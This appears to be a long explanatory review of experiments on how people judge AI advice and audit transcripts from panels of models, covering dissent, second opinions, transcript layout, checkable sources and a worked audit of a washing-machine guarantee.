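Five advisers: 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 67.2%

The next table compares these figures with the majority's accuracy, adds a panel of nine, and shows what would happen if an auditor flagged every non-unanimous verdict.

| Advisers | Majority right | Some dissent | Wrong verdicts among those with dissent | Right verdicts flagged |
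|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 48.0% | 20% | 43% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 67.2% | 9% | 65% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 86.6% | 2% | 86% |

With nine advisers, this auditor would flag most correct verdicts, even though the panel is rarely wrong. A better rule uses the size of the majority. With five independent advisers, flagging only 3–2 votes would catch 88% of wrong verdicts and flag 22% of correct ones. Real models often make the same errors, so the rule would catch fewer wrong verdicts in practice.

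Sasahara and colleagues mostly use a stricter definition of dissent, which requires at least two advisers on each side, because a lone dissenter may have made a mistake. By that definition, three advisers can never show dissent, and five advisers that are each right 80% of the time show it on 26% of questions. A panel of 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time would show it on 61% of questions, although its majority would almost never be wrong.

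The paper also compares how quickly such splits and correct majorities become more common as the panel grows. When each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80%, splits eventually become at least as likely, starting at 14 advisers for 70% accuracy and 6 for 60%. The paper proposes testing different ways of presenting the votes at these panel sizes, but the results don't show that people start to get confused there.

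People sometimes have good reason to trust a verdict less when advisers split. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. An auditor is therefore right to trust an 8–6 verdict less than usual, but would be wrong to trust it less than a single adviser's verdict.

### Second opinions

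The same trade-off appeared in earlier experiments with two opinions. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the judgements of an AI that classified 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, most people also saw another online worker's judgements, without reasons.

These second opinions led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers and reject more of its right ones, with no significant change in accuracy. Opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 12.0 percentage points and increased rejection of right answers by 6.1. If an AI's accuracy is a, and both effects stay the same, the second opinion improves people's accuracy only if:

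(1 − a) × 12.0 > a × 6.1

This is true when a is below about 66%. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time, so these figures imply a loss of about 1.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change in this experiment.

Some of the second opinions were also very poor. The workers' rates of agreement with the AI imply that the best group was right about 72% of the time, the middle group 52% and the worst group 42%. On a question with two possible answers, random guessing would do about as well as the middle group and better than the worst. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to being contradicted than of how much a good second opinion could help them.

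In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI and others that it came from a person. The opinions came from the same workers in both cases, and the label made little difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

A third experiment let people request a second opinion, but only about a third ever did. Those who asked for opinions from the better workers accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who had no such option, and did not reject significantly more right answers. This is encouraging because people may ask for help mainly when they have noticed a problem. But the comparison involved only 31 pairs of people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. As a group, everyone who had the option still rejected more right answers.

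### Several answers from one model

A single model can also produce disagreement by giving different answers to the same question. In a 2024 experiment, 252 people read one, two or three ChatGPT passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. The researchers told everyone that the passages came from an AI assistant, and participants could not look anything up.

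When two or three passages agreed on the wrong answer, 15 of the 16 people who had been right at first gave up their answer. When the passages agreed on the right answer, 25 of the 26 people who had been wrong adopted it. When three passages split two to one, 11 of 16 people gave up a right answer to follow a wrong majority, and 27 of 38 gave up a wrong answer to follow a right majority. So people kept their own answer 31% of the time when the majority was wrong and 29% of the time when it was right. Here too, dissent made people more likely to keep their own answer but no better at judging when they should, although the numbers are small and all come from one question.

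Contradictions made some people read more carefully. The researchers found that people scored higher on comprehension questions when two passages contradicted each other, after adjusting for how many of the passages were right. They found no significant benefit with three passages, and some of those readers said they simply followed the majority. People also thought less of the AI when its answers conflicted.

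### Agreement that grows during a conversation

In a council, models may start out divided and end up agreeing. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied how people react to this. Their 127 participants each chatted with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. In one group, all three agents argued against the participant's opinion from the start. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, one agent opposed the participant at first, a second joined it in round three, and the last joined in round four.

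On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start, and least when only one did. Their confidence also rose quickly when all three opposed them from the start. When the agents joined the opposition one by one, confidence rose later, but by the end it was higher than in the group with a single opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, even when the agents add no new evidence.

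The researchers decided in advance when each agent would change sides, so a change was not evidence about the right answer. The agents also argued against whatever the participant believed, whether or not it was true. The experiment therefore shows how agreement persuades people, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

Some participants dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men", or suspected that someone had staged the agreement when an agent switched positions without explaining why. A few became surer of their original opinion because the agents seemed to be pressuring them. An auditor reading a finished transcript may feel less of this pressure because the arguments aren't aimed at them, but the experiment didn't test this.

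Mishra and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that agreement persuades people even when it is uninformative. In their used-car experiment, the AI assessed the photographs and the specifications separately, and it was equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed. Seeing both assessments still made people follow the overall advice more often when the two agreed, but did not change their decisions when the two disagreed.

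That last result differs from the experiments with separate advisers, where disagreement made people more independent. Perhaps the car buyers assumed that the system had already resolved the conflict, since they saw two of its parts along with its overall advice. If so, a council's final verdict could cancel much of the caution that disagreement among its members would otherwise produce.

### Should auditors see the dissent?

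The main argument for showing dissent is that it makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer just because several models gave it. Showing the vote also lets auditors trust a 2–1 result less than a 3–0 one, as they should.

The evidence that dissent confuses people is fairly thin. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, a few people wrote that disagreement had confused them, and confidence fell after split votes. But people with three or five advisers did not rate the advice as significantly more confusing than people with one did. Lower confidence is also appropriate when disagreement among the advisers shows that the question is hard.

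A more serious objection is that dissent leads people to reject right answers. On the income task, people facing a 2–1 majority kept 39 more of every 100 right answers than people facing a 3–0 majority, but they also left 44 more of every 100 wrong answers uncorrected. If both mistakes are equally harmful, dissent helps on balance only when the majority is wrong in more than 53% of the cases where the person disagrees with it. For the reoffending and dating tasks, the threshold is about 40%.

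Suppose that people are right 64% of the time, each adviser is right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. When a person disagrees with a 2–1 majority, the probability that the majority is wrong is:

(0.30 × 0.64) / (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.36) ≈ 43%

The extra resistance would therefore slightly improve accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks but reduce it on the income task. It could be worthwhile on all three for an auditor who worries more about missed errors than false alarms. When the majority is unanimous, the same calculation gives only 12%, so people would usually be right to accept its answer. That figure would be higher for models that make the same mistakes.

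Sasahara and colleagues suggest showing the size of the majority and explaining how much disagreement to expect from a panel of that size. For example, an auditor might read that five good advisers disagree on most questions and that a 4–1 vote is still strong support. This could reduce false alarms without hiding the dissent, but nobody has tested it on people. They also recommend keeping any minority warning about a potentially serious risk visible, whatever the vote.

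A dissenter can also offer evidence as well as a vote. The advisers in the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba could point to a person's age or working hours, but no such fact settles whether someone earns more than $50,000. Participants could therefore count the advisers on each side but could not check which side was right. In the lease example, by contrast, the outvoted model cites clause 9, which an auditor can look up regardless of how many models disagree.

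## How should transcripts be presented and read?

An auditor can look up a cited source only after finding the sentence that cites it. Designers choose the layout and length of a transcript, and auditors choose what to read first and what to check. Few experiments have tested these choices on exchanges between models, so most of the evidence comes from studies of a single model's reasoning or of simpler tasks such as mazes.

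### Plain steps or a structured layout

Some tools organise a model's reasoning into a plan or a series of sub-questions. Lim and colleagues tested whether this helps people find errors. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and 50 students looked for mistakes in the solutions, some of which contained one inserted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. One format added an agreement score, similar to a panel's vote, based on how many of GPT-5's five attempts reached the same answer.

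| Format | Errors noticed | False alarms | Faulty step located | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 (92%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 11 |
| Steps with agreement score | 43 of 46 (93%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 13 |
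| Sub-questions | 24 of 26 (92%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 11 |
| General template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 7 |

The format hardly affected whether people noticed an error. By the usual formula, d′ was between 2.2 and 2.9 in every format, and the differences come from a few judgements. The format had more effect on whether people found the faulty step. Those who named a step picked the right one in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps, but in only 12 of 21 when GPT-5 had written a plan first (p ≈ 0.004 in a simple test, uncorrected for the number of formats). People did about as well with sub-questions as with plain steps.

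Lim and colleagues also warn that the formats people preferred produced more false alarms. This is less certain, because the difference between two false alarms out of 26 with plain steps and five out of 24 with sub-questions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). The preference was also modest, since plans won only two more votes than plain steps. Participants most often chose plain steps as the format that made errors easiest to detect.

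The agreement score had no visible benefit. People noticed errors and raised false alarms at about the same rates as with a direct answer, and nobody voted for the score as the most helpful format.

All these detection rates are probably higher than an auditor could expect from a real transcript. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and readers can often find the kinds of errors that were inserted in the text itself. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could spot an error by noticing that a number had changed between versions.

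Participants also often disagreed about which step mattered most to the answer, a result that may apply more directly to transcripts. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If readers can't agree on the key step in a four-step solution, designers shouldn't assume they will find the decisive sentence in a three-model discussion.

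### How much to show

More material can make people accept a conclusion more often without helping them judge it. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues used four versions of the same advice, which was right 75% of the time. In the table, a flag is a decision that differed from the overall advice, and the last two columns are calculated with the formulas for d′ and c.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Wrong advice flagged | Right advice flagged | d′ | c |
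|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 44% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Advice and separate assessments | 63.1% | 36% | 28% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Advice and explanation | 63.9% | 40% | 28% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 66.9% | 35% | 23% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Accept everything | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Accuracy rose with each addition, but d′ hardly changed, and no group reached the acceptance baseline. The harm was clearest when the assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, because showing both reduced the share of wrong advice that people flagged from 37.5% to 25.0%. The share stayed at about 46% when the assessments disagreed.

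Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. This might avoid the false reassurance, but users who learned the rule could infer agreement when no assessments were shown. The researchers also suggest explaining why the assessments conflict, instead of giving a separate argument for each. In a council's transcript, that would mean stating that the models disagree about whether clause 9 applies, and putting the clause beside that statement.

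A shorter record is not necessarily better. In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged answers slightly more accurately with the full reasoning trace than with a summary, but the groups were too small to show which is better. What a summary leaves out probably matters more than its length. Including the case against the answer, as a two-sided explanation does, may be more useful than including a third argument for it.

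### Making claims cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) argues that people weigh effort when deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. They can accept it with no effort, solve the problem themselves, or check the AI's explanation. If checking takes about as much work as solving the problem, many people will just accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

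Participants in one study chose among four possible exits from a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which took much more effort to solve alone, seeing the route made people accept fewer wrong exits.

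The researchers then gave other participants the same routes in words, such as "left, up, right". These people accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no route. The written directions contained everything needed to expose the error, but following them square by square was tedious. Transcripts may have the same problem, because they are also prose that the reader has to compare with something else.

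In a small follow-up, the suggested route through the maze changed colour where it crossed a wall. Fifteen people each judged three wrong suggestions and accepted none of them. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, so people's effort depends partly on what they can gain.

Software can rarely mark errors in a transcript as clearly as the colour change marked wall crossings in the experiment. The maze software could do this because it already had the locations of the walls. A tool that could mark errors in arguments the same way would leave little need for an auditor. Every wrong route in the experiment also had a visible fault, but an argument that omits clause 9 may not have one.

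Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. In their view, whether an explanation accurately describes the model's own reasoning has little bearing on how much it helps. They compare useful explanations to solutions of NP problems, which can be very hard to find but are easy to check.

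Their paper sorts 29 tests from earlier research by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tests where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. People working with the AI did this in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three they also did it when they saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

The pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own classification of the tests, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed one of the five successes, the 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, and found that its result may owe more to what participants already knew. Checking can also reveal a flaw in an argument without showing that its conclusion is wrong. If a suggested route goes through a wall, another route may still lead to the same exit. Likewise,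 refuting one argument for 1 April doesn't prove that the notice period ends on another date.

Links to sources let people check claims, but most people don't use them. In the experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the kind of person who opens them.

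When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links also raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation undid much of the benefit of links. People rejected 31.8% of wrong answers with links alone, but only 23.1% with links and an explanation.

Visible contradictions helped people reject wrong answers. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. But they still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though most readers should have been able to spot the contradictions.

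A designer should put the relevant passage next to the disputed claim, so the auditor can read it without opening anything. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, selected quotations improved accuracy, but search results without quotations did not. The passage should include enough surrounding text to show whether it applies. For example, an auditor who sees the full text of clause 9 can tell whether it covers only rent reminders, which a six-word extract might not show.

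### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Auditors could also form their own view before the system's conclusion influences them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. They received suggestions from an AI that identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

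Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own decision first, which they could then revise. These last three designs are called "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think for themselves.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 57%. These averages imply that people rejected slightly more of the AI's right choices with the forcing designs, about 33% instead of 28%. That would put d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right choices from wrong ones, at roughly 0.5 with the forcing designs and 0.2 when people saw the choice immediately. The designs may therefore have improved people's judgement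 as well as made them more independent.

The evidence for deciding first is weaker than these figures suggest, because the figures combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from each other. The forcing designs also did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions for the complete decision, which included the replacement ingredient. When the AI was wrong, people with the forcing designs still identified the right ingredient less often than people with no AI help (27% versus 49%).

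*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, also found that people made more wrong decisions when they saw a wrong suggestion than when they saw none. This was true whether the suggestion came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. This is a good reason to hide the verdict at first, although it doesn't show that the verdict won't sway people who have already decided.

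*More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment on panels of AI advisers in which most people who had first recorded a correct answer still abandoned it when three advisers all gave the same wrong one.

Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone who would have switched half the time would switch about 37% of the time if they were one point more confident. This held after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right, so some of the resistance came from confidence alone. The analysis was unplanned and covered only 27 people.

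Recording a view on each part of the question may work better than committing to one overall answer. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. Participants first stated how much each aspect of an application, such as grades or research ability, affected the applicant's chances, and then discussed their points of disagreement with an AI. They made better decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than people who had an ordinary AI assistant with explanations. The study was exploratory and used cases that both people and the AI found difficult. The AI could also revise its views during the conversation, whereas a finished transcript is fixed.

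A tool could show the question and the source first, then the transcript's arguments, and reveal the verdict only after the auditor has recorded an answer. This would keep auditors from counting the verdict twice. Designers would have to test whether auditors then revise their answers sensibly or merely defend them.

### Finding the faulty step in a long record

Experts take surprisingly long to find one mistake in a long record. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents had tried and failed to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts had to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong.

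The experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes each. At that rate, an auditor with 20 transcripts a day would need more than nine hours to review them. Much of the work involved checking information that wasn't in the logs. For example, the experts had to visit web pages to find out whether an agent had overlooked something. Even so, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial judgements.

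They knew that every log ended in failure, whereas an auditor has to find out whether anything is wrong. But an auditor doesn't have to decide which agent was most to blame, and a discussion about a lease is much easier to follow than a log full of web searches.

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition is also useful to auditors because it separates mistakes that change the conclusion from those that don't. For example, correcting a misspelling of the landlord's name would leave the date unchanged, but correcting the mistake of counting 3 March as day one would change it.

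AI could do some of the searching, but it was not reliable in 2025. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not good enough for practical use either, though current models may well do much better.

Transcripts can also be presented as layered summaries. *DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool that summarises a multi-agent system's behaviour at several levels, so that users can start with the overall plan and work down to individual actions. Users found more failures in a fixed time with this tool, 3.67 on average, including skipped steps and unclear instructions from one agent to another. This is encouraging evidence from real multi-agent logs, but it concerns the problems developers have in running such systems, and the count of failures found doesn't include false alarms.

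A transcript for auditors could likewise put each model's first answer and the disputed claims at the top, with the full exchange underneath. The full exchange has to stay available because the model that writes the summary might leave out clause 9.

### A worked audit

Suppose a customer asks whether a two-year guarantee covers the broken pump in her washing machine. She bought the machine on 10 May 2024 and received it on 24 May 2024, and the pump failed on 18 May 2026. Three models read the twelve-page guarantee and discuss the question.

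Model A answers that the repair is covered, because section 2 starts the guarantee on the day of delivery. Model B gives the same answer and adds that manufacturers usually count from delivery. Model C answers that it is not covered, because section 6 limits the guarantee on pumps to twelve months. Model A replies that section 6 applies only to machines in commercial use. Model C changes its answer, and the system reports a unanimous answer that the repair is covered.

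An auditor at a consumer advice service could check this in five steps, some of which have more experimental support than others.

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Judge the question before seeing the verdict | Some. Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance, but only for three designs combined and with a single AI. |
| Find the disputed claim that would change the answer | No direct test. Readers in the experiment by Lim and colleagues often disagreed about which step mattered. |
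| Check that claim in the source | The best supported step. Links and quotations helped people judge a single AI's answers. |
| Look for conditions that no model mentioned | No test with people. Park and colleagues found that a list of error types helped AI checkers notice omissions. |
| Accept or flag the verdict | No test of the whole sequence. |

The auditor starts with the customer's question and the dates. Two years from the purchase is 10 May 2026, so she writes down that the repair is probably not covered, that she is about 60% sure, and that the answer depends on when the guarantee starts.

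She then reads the discussion. The models agree that the guarantee starts on delivery. She had assumed otherwise, so she makes a note to check. The dispute about section 6 is more important, because if that section applies to this machine, the guarantee on the pump ended in 2025, whichever start date is right. She treats the models' vote as two to one for now, because Model C changed its answer only after Model A's claim about commercial use, which she has not yet confirmed.

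Next she opens the guarantee. Under Section 2, cover does start on delivery, so her first answer was based on a mistake. Section 6 is headed "Machines in commercial use", and the customer uses hers at home. Model A was right on both points, and Model C's change of answer was justified.

Every point the models argued about now supports the verdict. Many auditors would stop here, but this one reads the remaining section headings to check for anything the models missed. Section 9, "Registration", makes the guarantee valid only if the owner registers the machine within thirty days of delivery. None of the models mentioned this requirement, and the customer did not say whether she had registered.

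The auditor flags the verdict and asks the customer whether she registered the machine in time. If she did, the repair is covered. If she didn't, all three models were wrong.
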